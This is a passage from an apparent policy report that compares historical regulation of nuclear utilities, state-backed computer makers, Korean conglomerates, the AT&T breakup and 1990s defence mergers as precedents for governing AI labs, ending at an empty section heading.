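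Pricing the insurance would be difficult. Trout cites two legal scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could tell a careful lab from a careless one. He replies that insurers could at least charge according to the size and type of a lab's business, and refuse to cover firms without certain safeguards. That would be better than no price at all, but it would not do what nuclear inspections do.

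Competition between the labs is a bigger problem for the comparison. In 1979 American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer could tell another utility why a valve had failed without losing his employer any customers. INPO could collect and circulate every utility's mistakes because the states had already removed competition. AI labs are rivals, and Trout acknowledges that distrust and antitrust law would make it harder for them to share such information. There are also far fewer labs than reactors. If five labs insured one another, each would pay a fifth of the damage after an accident, and a large enough accident could ruin all five.

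### Japan

Japanese electricity companies also had regional monopolies and a price formula much like the Bell System's. The largest, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), supplied Tokyo. Private firms carried out the national policy of developing nuclear power. From 2001 the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan had thus combined promotion and safety regulation, which the United States had separated in 1974.

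In August 2002 NISA disclosed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years, concealing cracks in its reactors. A former General Electric inspector had reported this to the government two years earlier, and officials had given his name to TEPCO. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The penalty was severe, but NISA remained part of the ministry.

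On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 45 feet high cut off power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The damage came to more than $200 billion, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. TEPCO said nobody could have foreseen such a wave. Nuclear Engineering International reported in *A manmade accident* that Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed ten people from outside government to a commission that held 900 hours of hearings.

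The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) rejected TEPCO's excuse. It found that the company and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. It called the accident man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" (quoted in beSpacific's *Report*). For example, regulators told operators that they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. AT&T had similarly written a letter for the US defense secretary to sign in 1953, but the Japanese regulators had asked for the help.

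TEPCO neglected its defences even though it was a monopoly whose price formula would eventually have made customers pay for a higher sea wall, with a return for shareholders. The commission found that TEPCO feared new safety rules could interrupt the running of its plants and help people who were suing to close them, because any improvement would suggest that the existing plants were unsafe. Years of official assurances that the plants were safe therefore gave the company a reason not to improve them.

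Japan is also evidence against blaming liability caps for careless operators. Japanese law gave reactor owners unlimited liability for accident damage, but this did not make TEPCO cautious. Its managers may have doubted that such an accident could happen, or assumed that the state would not let Tokyo's electricity supplier go bankrupt. The state did rescue the company. It created a fund to help TEPCO pay compensation, and in July 2012 it bought a majority of the company's voting shares.

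The commission traced the root causes to the organisations and the regulatory system rather than to the competence of particular people. Other inquiries broadly agreed. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the four main investigations and finds that they generally identified the same basic problems, though TEPCO's own report differed on some points. This agreement deserves more confidence because the investigations' sponsors distrusted one another.

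*10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a review by the think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, described how the division of labour between the state and the companies had damaged the companies. Because the state made the policy and set the standards, managers could answer any criticism with "we kept the standards the government told us". Officials relied on the companies' engineers to know whether the standards were good enough.

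In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. New rules limited its staff's return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority issued tougher standards in 2013, which existing plants had to meet before restarting. The industry set up an inspection body modelled on INPO. The government opened the household electricity market to competition in 2016, ending the regional monopolies.

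Japan's rescue of TEPCO gave the state a reason to be lenient with the company. As majority owner, the state now benefits when TEPCO's reactors run, much as the British Treasury benefited from Anglo-Persian's oil. Even so, in 2021 the new regulator barred TEPCO from restarting its largest plant because of security failures, and kept the ban until December 2023. TEPCO had good reason to take the threat of a long ban seriously, since Japan had already managed for several years with nearly all its reactors shut.

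## Protected computer makers in Europe and heavy industry in South Korea, 1964 to 1990

In the 1960s ministers in Paris and London came to believe that a country without its own computer maker would depend on the United States for its defence as well as its trade. Engineers needed computers to design warheads and missiles, and offices were starting to need them for payrolls and taxes. American makers, above all IBM, had a far larger home market than any European firm, and American defence and space agencies bought many of their machines. France and Britain each built up a national champion in response. Lina Khan draws partly on these firms to argue that protected foreign companies fell behind while Washington was suing IBM and AT&T.

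### France's Plan Calcul

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the largest French computer maker, and the new management dropped two of Bull's own computers. Also in the mid-1960s, the US government refused export licences for IBM and Control Data machines that the French atomic energy commission wanted for its hydrogen bomb work. These two events led the French government to act on its worries, and in July 1966 President Charles de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry.

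The French government gave subsidies and preferential orders to a new company, Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and spent more than $100 million on the plan in its first five years. CII began by building computers under licence from another American firm. Its own large machines appeared only around 1970, after France had already tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. In 1971 IBM still had more than half the market in almost every European country.

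*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history that draws on the programme's archives, finds that French ministers ended up financing, running and buying from the computer industry, which made it the kind of arsenal they had wanted to avoid creating.

CII then joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European venture, Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. That year Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had long opposed the Plan Calcul, was elected president of France. One of CII's shareholders, a rival of Siemens, also turned against the venture. Unidata collapsed, and in 1976, ten years after the plan began, CII merged into Honeywell-Bull, which gave the French champion an American co-owner.

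The plan's research institute survives as Inria, and CII's small Mitra 15 computer sold well. French software companies also prospered, although the plan had left them to compete without preferential orders.

### ICL

Britain had a stronger computer industry to protect. In 1968 the Labour government arranged the merger of two British makers into International Computers Limited (ICL). Together the two had about half of new orders at home. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, told the Commons that the nation could not "afford to depend wholly on foreign or foreign-controlled manufacturers" (Hansard, 1968). The Board of Trade chose not to refer the merger to the Monopolies Commission, but IBM and other American firms could still sell in Britain.

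| Date | What the state gave ICL | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | £3.5 million for shares, and up to £13.5 million in research grants | A minimum rise in research spending |
| Until the end of 1980 | Orders for large government computers, without competition | Satisfactory price, performance and delivery |
| 1972 | £14.2 million for research | A continued research programme |
| 1981 | A guarantee of up to £200 million in bank loans for two years | Close monitoring, and consultation on major management changes |

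The 1968 grants had a weak performance condition, which ICL could meet by spending more on research, whether or not its computers improved. The condition on government orders was better targeted, since it concerned the machines themselves, but the officials who decided whether a machine was satisfactory worked for a government that owned part of the company. During the 1968 debate a Conservative MP, David Price, read out a journalist's warning that this would put civil servants in "an invidious position". From April 1971 to June 1972 ICL won 15 of the 21 contracts for general-purpose government computers without competition, according to Hansard (1972).

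Price also doubted that the British market was big enough. Britain had about 1,400 of the Western world's roughly 50,000 computers at the end of 1967, yet ICL planned to offer nearly as wide a range as makers that sold worldwide. He wanted the British firms to find European partners. Benn had already told another MP that leaving two small British companies to pursue different technologies would have been "a great mistake", so the government had put the merger before any international grouping.

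ICL's results looked respectable for a decade. The yearly figures in Hansard (1977) add up to £57 million in government payments to ICL between 1968 and 1976, including the purchase of the state's shares. John Garrett, an opposition MP, told Parliament that ICL's turnover had risen from £150 million in 1972 to £624 million in 1979, with about half of its sales abroad (Hansard, 1981). He also said that the Conservative government elected in 1979 had sold the state's shares at a profit of £24 million. The government could reserve its own orders for ICL, but it could not stop other customers from buying American computers. Garrett put ICL's share of the British market at 35 percent, and said that imports had grown from 20 to 60 percent of the market for computers and related products in ten years.

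ICL's profits fell sharply in the six months to September 1980. European and world trade rules ended the preference ICL received in government orders that December, too late to have caused the fall. ICL's chairman blamed the fall on high interest rates, inflation and the strong pound. IBM had also been cutting prices since January 1979, and some MPs thought ICL was making too many kinds of computer.

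The industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, disliked state intervention in industry, but in March 1981 he offered to guarantee ICL's loans. He explained, in Hansard's *International Computers Ltd*, that about 20 government departments, including defence and tax collection, ran vital operations on ICL machines worth more than £300 million. Favouring ICL to avoid relying on foreign suppliers had made Britain dependent on the company. In *Future of ICL*, a letter to Joseph, his fellow minister Barney Hayhoe welcomed the "breathing space" but said the government needed to deal quickly with further problems from this dependence.

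The guarantee cost nothing unless the banks called on it, so ministers left it out of public borrowing. When an MP asked what a private lender would have charged for the same promise, the minister, Kenneth Baker, said that as far as he knew nobody had inquired. Parliament also learned less about this rescue than about the much smaller deal of 1968. Benn had published his agreement with the companies, but Baker kept the guarantee's terms confidential and in June declined to give MPs regular figures on ICL's finances.

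ICL survived by giving up some of the independent technology the state had paid to preserve. A new managing director cancelled its development of advanced chips and arranged to use technology from the Japanese company Fujitsu, according to BCS's *ICL a British flagship*. STC, a British telephone-equipment maker, took over ICL in 1984. In 1990 Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of ICL for $1.3 billion, as Time's *A Trojan Horse in Europe* reported. ICL outlasted CII and offered British customers an alternative to IBM for two decades, but it did not make Britain independent of foreign computer technology.

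### South Korea's bargain with its conglomerates

South Korea's effort was more ambitious than Europe's and started from a much weaker industrial base. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to provide more of their own defence, and South Koreans feared that American troops would leave. Unlike North Korea, the South had no arms industry. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) describes how this fear led President Park Chung-hee to launch the heavy and chemical industry drive in January 1973. It targeted steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Early attempts to make weapons had failed partly because the materials were poor, so planners started with the materials.

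In 1969 the World Bank helped block a South Korean steel mill, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". A state-owned company, later called POSCO, built a mill anyway with Japanese money and became one of the world's leading steelmakers.

The drive relied mainly on cheap credit. Half of all domestic lending was subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below the benchmark. Firms in the chosen industries could also claim tax holidays and import their equipment nearly duty-free.

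The economist Alice Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), explained why these favours did not make their recipients lazy. The state gave subsidies in return for performance, particularly exports, and withheld further support from firms that did badly. Suppose a shipyard borrows $100 million at 5 percentage points below the usual rate, saving $5 million a year. If it misses its export target, it may lose the next cheap loan. Officials can carry out that threat because the shipyard would lose the savings but would not have to close.

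Exports were a good measure of performance because foreign shipowners had no reason to favor a Korean shipyard or the ministry that supported it, and could buy from Japan instead. A firm could still abuse the measure by selling abroad at a loss to meet its target and charging Korean customers more. But the target was harder to meet than ICL's requirement to spend more on research.

Korea also avoided relying on one company in each industry. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024), a study of Korean innovation, notes that the government gave benefits to several of the large family conglomerates, or *chaebol*, competing in the same market. If one failed to deliver, officials could shift support to another. Britain had given up that option in computers by merging its manufacturers in 1968.

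### Did the drive work?

Lane compared the industries that Park's government targeted with other Korean manufacturing industries, using yearly data from 1967 to 1986. For each year, he measured how much the gap between the two groups differed from the gap in 1972. In a hypothetical case, if an ordinary industry's output doubled after 1972 and a targeted industry's quadrupled, the targeted industry would have twice the output it would have had by keeping pace, a relative gain of 100 percent.

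The actual gain in output was more than 100 percent. Labour productivity rose over 15 percent more than in other industries, and targeted industries became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. Industries that bought from them also grew, but Lane found little benefit for industries that supplied them. Much of the export success appeared only after 1979, when Park's assassination led to the end of the drive. This delay may help explain why earlier studies were less favourable. Yoo, for example, argued in 1990 that the drive had harmed Korea's exports compared with those of similar economies.

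The method works only if both groups of industries would have developed similarly without the policy. Lane checked this using the years before 1973, and he also compared Korean industries with the same industries in other countries. A more serious problem is that the planners may have chosen industries that were about to grow anyway, since they borrowed from Japan's plans and picked industries in which Japan had already succeeded. But foreign lenders who looked at the same industries had expected them to fail.

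These estimates do not show that the drive was worth its cost. Savers, taxpayers and firms without policy loans all helped pay for it, and a comparison between industries cannot detect a burden that fell on all of them equally. Lane found no sign, though, that the drive had reduced investment in the industries left out, which answers one version of this objection. His study also does not test Amsden's explanation, because it compares industries that received support with industries that did not. A test of performance conditions would need some firms that received the same cheap loans without having to export.

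South Korea's politics also limit the lesson. Park could start the drive only after seizing dictatorial powers in late 1972. Lane considers the setting useful for research because fear of invasion, rather than lobbying, determined which industries got the money. But for the same reason, his results provide little evidence about how well such a policy would work in a democracy where companies can lobby for the loans.

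### Firms too important to punish

Park had shown early that he could punish businessmen. After taking power in 1961, his junta arrested many of the richest for profiteering, then released them on the understanding that they would invest in the industries it wanted. The chaebol were still small enough for this to work. They grew enormously during the heavy-industry drive, and they kept their size after the government dismantled the system of cheap loans it had used to discipline them.

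Later presidents also granted clemency but got much less in return. Lee Kun-hee, the chairman of Samsung, received a pardon in 1997 for a bribery conviction and another in 2009 for a tax evasion conviction. The second allowed him to help South Korea's bid for the Winter Olympics. Chey Tae-won, who ran the SK group, received pardons in 2008 and 2015. In 2022 the government pardoned Lee's son, Lee Jae-yong, saying the economy needed him. His crimes included bribery in a scandal that brought down President Park Geun-hye, the daughter of Park Chung-hee.

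In all these cases, accountability failed after prosecutors and courts had done their jobs, when a president decided that keeping a convicted executive away from his company would harm the country. The heavy-industry drive of the 1970s was only one cause, since the chaebol continued to expand for decades after it ended, but it helped create firms whose owners could expect this treatment. Officials could use export targets to judge whether a company was productive, but not to find out whether its chairman was paying bribes.

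### Airbus and the argument against state shares

Airbus has lasted longer than Europe's computer champions. European governments founded it around 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and lent it much of the cost of new models in return for a levy on each aircraft sold. Its success, like that of Korean exporters, depended on customers who could buy elsewhere. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. The World Trade Organization later found that some of the governments' loans were unlawful subsidies, though it also ruled against some American support for Boeing.

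Political interference damaged Airbus. The company had spread its work among several countries to satisfy their governments, and engineers in Germany and France used different versions of the same design software for the A380, its largest airliner. In 2006 it emerged that the wiring did not fit, and the programme fell more than two years behind. The French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs.

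R Street, an American free-market think tank, used this episode in 2026 to argue against OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake to the US government. It put the initial loss from the delay at $7 billion and quoted the company's chief executive, who called political interference "a poison". It claimed more broadly that government ownership of such companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". Yet R Street describes Airbus's results as mixed and accepts that the company became a serious competitor to Boeing. POSCO is another exception. A government shareholding can clearly do harm, but these two companies show that it doesn't always lead to decline.

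R Street's two other cases are weaker than they look. It blames the German government's stake in Deutsche Telekom for slow broadband and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But the Norwegian state owns most of Telenor, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, so state ownership cannot by itself explain the difference. At Renault, the French government spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to temporarily raise its stake from 15 to almost 20 percent, and used the votes to defeat a one-share-one-vote rule that would have reduced its influence. This shows that a government may spend heavily to keep its power over a company, but R Street offers no evidence that Renault's cars or profits suffered.

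R Street's strongest argument is about jobs. It points out that the Trump administration used a special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, much as France and Germany had argued over Airbus factories. A government that owns part of a company will find it hard to stay out of decisions that eliminate voters' jobs. Anyone designing a state stake in an AI lab should expect similar pressure over where the lab builds data centres.

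However, Britain would have depended on ICL even if the government had never bought shares in it. By 1981 the government had sold all its shares, but it still had to rescue the company because the government's tax and defence offices could not run without ICL's machines.

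## How the Bell System was broken up over the Pentagon's objections, 1974 to 1984

In 1981, while Britain was rescuing ICL, the US Justice Department was in court trying to break up AT&T. The American military depended on AT&T's network much as British government offices depended on ICL's computers. The Defense Department had helped AT&T avoid a break-up in the 1950s, and it now tried again.

### Why the Justice Department sued again

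The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let in the first competitors. Its 1968 Carterfone decision struck down AT&T's ban on connecting equipment to its network that did not come from a telephone company. A year later, the FCC allowed Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) to sell businesses private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. But MCI's calls still had to start and end on the wires of Bell's local companies, which could charge MCI more than they charged AT&T's long-distance department.

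Makers of telephones and switchboards faced a different obstacle. AT&T said that unfamiliar equipment might damage the network, so it made customers connect it through a protective device leased from AT&T. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, described evidence that the devices often arrived late and cost enough to keep some manufacturers out of the market. AT&T had concluded that it could certify safe equipment instead, but in 1972 it was still withholding support for certification to "buy time" to prepare for competition. The FCC later introduced its own registration scheme, and the network kept working. Greene noted in 1982 that AT&T could not prove at trial that removing the devices had caused any actual harm. That failure gave the government a reason to doubt AT&T's other warnings about the network.

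The 1956 settlement had relied on the FCC to restrain AT&T's prices. By the early 1970s the commission said it could not effectively regulate what Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturer, charged. Two former heads of its telephone bureau later testified that it had never been able to enforce the law against AT&T. They blamed the commission's small budget, its organisation and the difficulty of getting information from the company.

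MCI was also pressing for action, and the attorney general, William Saxbe, wanted to restore confidence in his department after the Watergate scandal. He sued AT&T on 20 November 1974. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* said that Bell had 82 percent of the country's telephones and that more than 90 percent of interstate calls travelled at least partly over its facilities. The department asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric and separate some or all of its long-distance business from some or all of its local companies. Legal disputes then held up the exchange of evidence for more than thirty months, and the trial did not begin until January 1981.

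### The Pentagon's case

Ronald Reagan became president five days after the trial opened, and his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the suit. In a study that AT&T submitted as evidence, the Defense Department argued that military needs required the Bell System to continue as "a regulated ... monopoly" that planned, designed and ran one network for the whole country, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981). The Defense Department warned that separating local exchanges from long-distance lines would do substantial harm. It also said that the Justice Department did not understand how the network worked or how it responded in a disaster.

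The Pentagon's objection was serious. If an attack destroyed a long-distance switching centre, a company that owned the whole route could see the damage, reroute calls and send its own crews with parts from its own factory. If three companies shared the route, each would see only its own section, and they might have to settle who repaired what while a commander waited to give an order. Even willing companies would need to have practised together and chosen compatible equipment.

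Because the plaintiff was the United States, AT&T offered the Defense Department's study as an admission by its opponent. The court therefore looked into how the department had produced it. AT&T had not drafted the study, unlike the defense secretary's 1953 letter, but its employees had attended at least three meetings, supplied a box of material and given their opinions on various forms of break-up. The department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, and nobody at its communications agency seemed to have the skills to check them.

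The court admitted the study anyway, because the Defense Department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But it gave the study less weight than it would have given an independent one. The court did not blame AT&T for answering a request, and was more critical of the department's staff. The department had relied on AT&T's engineers to work out how much it depended on the company, and its warning would have been far more persuasive if it had employed a few network engineers of its own.

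The suit's opponents also worked through a task force that included the Defense and Commerce departments but not the Justice Department. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the task force advised Reagan to end the case. He did not order it ended. Commerce officials thought the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan's growing telecommunications industry, and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted Congress to settle the matter instead of a court.

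### Baxter presses on

The decision fell to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had become head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs" (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). He believed that regulating one part of a company gave it a reason to monopolise its unregulated parts.

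Baxter was concerned about cross-subsidy. Suppose AT&T spends $10 million designing an office switchboard but records the cost under local telephone service. The state commission lets it raise subscribers' bills by $10 million, and AT&T can then sell the switchboard for less than an equally efficient rival can. Selling Western Electric would stop this in equipment but not in long distance. Baxter therefore wanted to separate the local companies from everything else, although the Pentagon had warned against exactly that in its study.

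Accounts differ on how much political protection Baxter had. The Federal Judicial Center writes that the attorney general, William French Smith, backed him, mainly to defend the department's independence. According to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*, both of Baxter's superiors had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest, so he reported to the White House. In both accounts, nobody at the Justice Department was looking for a way to drop the suit, as Attorney General Herbert Brownell had been with an earlier one in 1953. The evidence was also public by then, because the government had spent four months presenting it in open court.

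### Terms that AT&T could accept

On 11 September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence showed repeated antitrust violations and that AT&T would have to refute it. AT&T's lawyers expected to lose, and a House bill threatened to impose stricter terms than the company had hoped to get from Congress. Its chairman, Charles Brown, later called divestiture the "least worst" of his alternatives, in Baxter, Brown and colleagues' *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*.

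The settlement of 8 January 1982 also met some of AT&T's aims by letting it keep Western Electric and Bell Labs and enter the computer market, which the 1956 decree had closed to it. Of its businesses, AT&T minded losing the local companies least, because they depended on subsidies from long-distance calls.

| Function | Before the break-up | From 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Local service | 22 companies under AT&T | The same companies, grouped under seven independent regional firms |
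| Long distance | AT&T, with advantages in reaching local customers | AT&T and its rivals, with a right to equal connections |
| Equipment for local companies | Mostly Western Electric | Any manufacturer |
| Computers | Closed to AT&T | Open to AT&T |

AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid a public review by presenting the deal as a change to the 1956 decree. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous" and reviewed the deal under the Tunney Act, which Congress had passed partly because of that decree. He considered leaving AT&T whole under a detailed court order. But he found that for thirty years AT&T had moved from one anticompetitive practice to another whenever regulators, courts or new technology closed off the previous one. To enforce an order broad enough to stop this, the court would have needed its own version of the FCC's telephone bureau.

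He approved the break-up in August 1982, on condition that he could approve the reorganisation plan and enforce the decree without waiting for either side to ask. He explained that AT&T's dealings with the Justice and Defense departments since the 1950s did "not instill confidence" that they had been protecting the public. He also let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages and barred AT&T from electronic publishing for at least seven years.

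Some critics wanted the local companies to become independent at once so that they could negotiate for themselves. Greene refused because this might disrupt the network for months or years, with "incalculable consequences to trade and defense". The decree planned for the separation more carefully than most of the earlier bargains had. AT&T had eighteen months to divide staff, wires and switches. Until September 1987, it had to give the local companies research, manufacturing and other support whenever they asked, ahead of other work. It also promised them free use of its existing patents and those issued over the next five years.

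AT&T completed its separation from the local Bell companies on 1 January 1984 (Congressional Research Service, 1984). The local companies took about $115 billion of assets, three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985).

### Security duties without a monopoly

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Modification of Final Judgment* required the local companies to provide, through a central organisation, "a single point of contact" for national security and emergencies. They gave the job to Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a research company that the seven regional firms owned together. An official who needed lines restored in several regions could then call Bellcore instead of calling each firm. The requirement did not cover AT&T, MCI or the other long-distance carriers, so the government still needed a way to coordinate them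 with the local companies.

In September 1982 Reagan created the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, with up to thirty senior industry executives as members. It could only advise, and its members had a commercial interest in what the government bought. But it helped set up the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, which opened in January 1984 with staff from both carriers and federal agencies. If a storm cut a military circuit, an agency's representative could explain which line mattered most, and each carrier's representative could direct that company's crews. In 1988 the FCC adopted common rules requiring carriers to restore designated lines before others.

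The security obligation therefore applied to anyone who carried the traffic, and the government could keep it in force as companies entered and left the market. The cost of security also became easier to see. AT&T could once have buried an extra cable and spread the expense over millions of telephone bills. A carrier with competitors might lose customers if it did the same, so officials had to decide how much protection they wanted and either pay for it or require every carrier to provide it.

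### Innovation after the break-up

Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether the break-up increased invention. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow technical groups, such as data-switching networks. The researchers compared 232 groups in which Bell had obtained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 others in the same broader classes. They counted patents by American inventors and measured how the gap between the two sets changed relative to 1981, the year before the settlement.

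The two sets followed similar paths from 1970 to 1981 and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 percent higher than the comparison predicted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and 63 percent of it came from firms that already held patents. The inventions also spread into about 7 percent more technical subgroups.

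Other changes could have contributed to the increase in patenting. The United States began to allow software patents in 1981, and new FCC rules for data services took effect in 1980. But the increase was still 16 percent when Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents. They also found that telecommunications companies spent more on research, which suggests that firms were not simply patenting ideas they would once have kept secret. It is harder to rule out a delayed response to the FCC and court decisions that had opened the market before 1982.

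Still, the result makes sense when compared with that of the free licences of 1956. Those licences brought no lasting rise in other companies' telecommunications inventions while the Bell companies bought nearly everything from Western Electric. The break-up let the Bell companies buy elsewhere, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Being able to sell to the Bell companies seems to have mattered more to inventors of telephone equipment than free licences did.

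Bell itself is harder to study because no single company was comparable. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared it with a weighted average of companies whose combined past patenting resembled Bell's (49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric). Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a shortfall of 24 percent. A similar comparison of highly cited patents found that the successors filed about 16 more a year. The estimated shortfall depends heavily on IBM, and the government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If IBM patented more as a result, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

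### What became of Bell Labs and the network

The break-up ended the contracts under which the local telephone companies had provided most of Bell Labs' funding, but the Labs survived. According to a 1989 Fortune article quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer, AT&T raised its research budget from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, and a tenth of the Labs' budget still went to basic research. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel prizes.

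The decline came after 1990, the last year the patent study covers. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs. Lucent shrank sharply when telecommunications companies cut their equipment purchases after 2000, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the merged firm withdrew from basic physics research. The break-up was probably one cause, since it removed the only customers who had to pay for research whether or not it led to a product. But AT&T chose to create Lucent, and Lucent might have kept more of its physicists if it had been financially stronger after the slump.

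The telephone companies recombined too. Congress replaced the decree with a new telecommunications law in 1996, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996) records that the decree ended on 8 February. One of the regional companies, SBC, bought two others, then paid $16 billion for AT&T in 2005 and took its name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Judgment* required the two firms to give up some fibre connections to buildings as a condition of the merger. By 2006 the seven regional companies had become three. The Pentagon had encouraged its weapons suppliers to merge in the 1990s, but the telephone companies merged to gain customers and lower costs. Their mergers did not restore the system the Pentagon had defended, because the remaining companies still competed with one another and none owned Western Electric's successor.

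### Which fears came true

The Pentagon was right that the break-up would complicate its work. AT&T had once arranged everything for a circuit between two distant bases, but now the circuit usually involved a local company at each end and a long-distance carrier between them. The government had to create new institutions to do what AT&T had done internally. Local subscribers also paid more and reported less satisfaction with their service.

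There is much less support for the larger fear that a divided network would fail in an emergency. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged a Verizon switching centre beside the World Trade Center, Verizon and other carriers restored enough service for the New York Stock Exchange to reopen six days later. Nuclear war would be a far harder test than repairing part of a city, and the public might never learn of a failure in military communications. But relying on a single network is also risky. In January 1990 a software error spread through AT&T's long-distance switches and blocked about half of its calls for nine hours, while its rivals' networks kept working.

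The Commerce Department's worry about foreign competition proved better founded. When the US government urged its allies in 2018 not to buy mobile networks from Huawei of China, it had no large American manufacturer to recommend instead, and Nokia of Finland owned Bell Labs. The break-up contributed to this by ending Western Electric's hold on the Bell companies as customers. But for two decades after 1984, the equipment business, first inside AT&T and then as Lucent, still had Bell Labs and a huge home market. If the government wanted to ensure it kept an American manufacturer, it could have paid for one directly, as it did for repair priorities and emergency planning, without giving one company control of the country's telephones.

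## Defence mergers and Boeing after 1993

In the Bell case, the Pentagon had argued for keeping one supplier intact. About ten years later, after the Cold War had ended, it asked its weapons makers to merge. The defence budget fell by more than 15 percent between 1991 and 1996, according to WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023). Companies that had expanded during the 1980s still had to pay for their factories and head offices, but would spread those costs over fewer aircraft and missiles.

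### Paying suppliers to merge

In 1993 the defense secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest contractors to a dinner that Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, later named the Last Supper. Perry showed the 20 to 25 guests a graph showing more companies than the smaller defense budget could support (Mullins 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*). He told them that some would go out of business and encouraged them to merge. In an interview soon afterwards, he predicted that most parts of the market would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s size (Aviation Week's *From The Archives*).

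The department also helped pay for restructuring after mergers. On 21 July 1993 it reversed a long-standing practice and let merged firms charge restructuring costs to the contracts they took over, provided, among other conditions, that the expected savings exceeded the costs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring*. Because restructuring usually meant dismissing staff, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs". By September 1996 the department had reimbursed four merged groups about $179 million, GAO reported. The department later estimated that seven mergers would save it a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000, according to GAO's *Restructuring Costs and Savings*.

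Those savings are hard to check because most were future costs the department expected to avoid, which never appear in a contractor's accounts. The savings test also left out competition, so a merger could pass it by closing a duplicate head office even if the Pentagon then had one fewer bidder for its next missile.

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and in 1997 Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas while Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. Aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). It also counted the suppliers of each type of weapon:

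| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The fall from 51 to 5 overstates how concentrated the whole market became. The five largest contractors received 21.7 percent of defence contract spending in 1990 and 31.3 percent in 2000. Their share was this low because the military also buys fuel, buildings and office supplies. But the suppliers of those goods cannot make tanks, so the table is a better guide to how much choice the Pentagon lost.

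Mullins argues that the dinner gets too much of the blame, since shrinking budgets, foreign competition and pressure from financiers were already pushing manufacturers to merge. General Electric had agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta in 1992, before the dinner. But the five largest contractors' share of spending had stayed roughly level for nine years and began to climb only in 1994. Perry probably hastened mergers that falling budgets would have caused anyway, by telling executives that their main customer would not object. The Pentagon did set a limit in 1998, when it supported the Justice Department in stopping a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

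### Fewer bids, but no clear rise in cost

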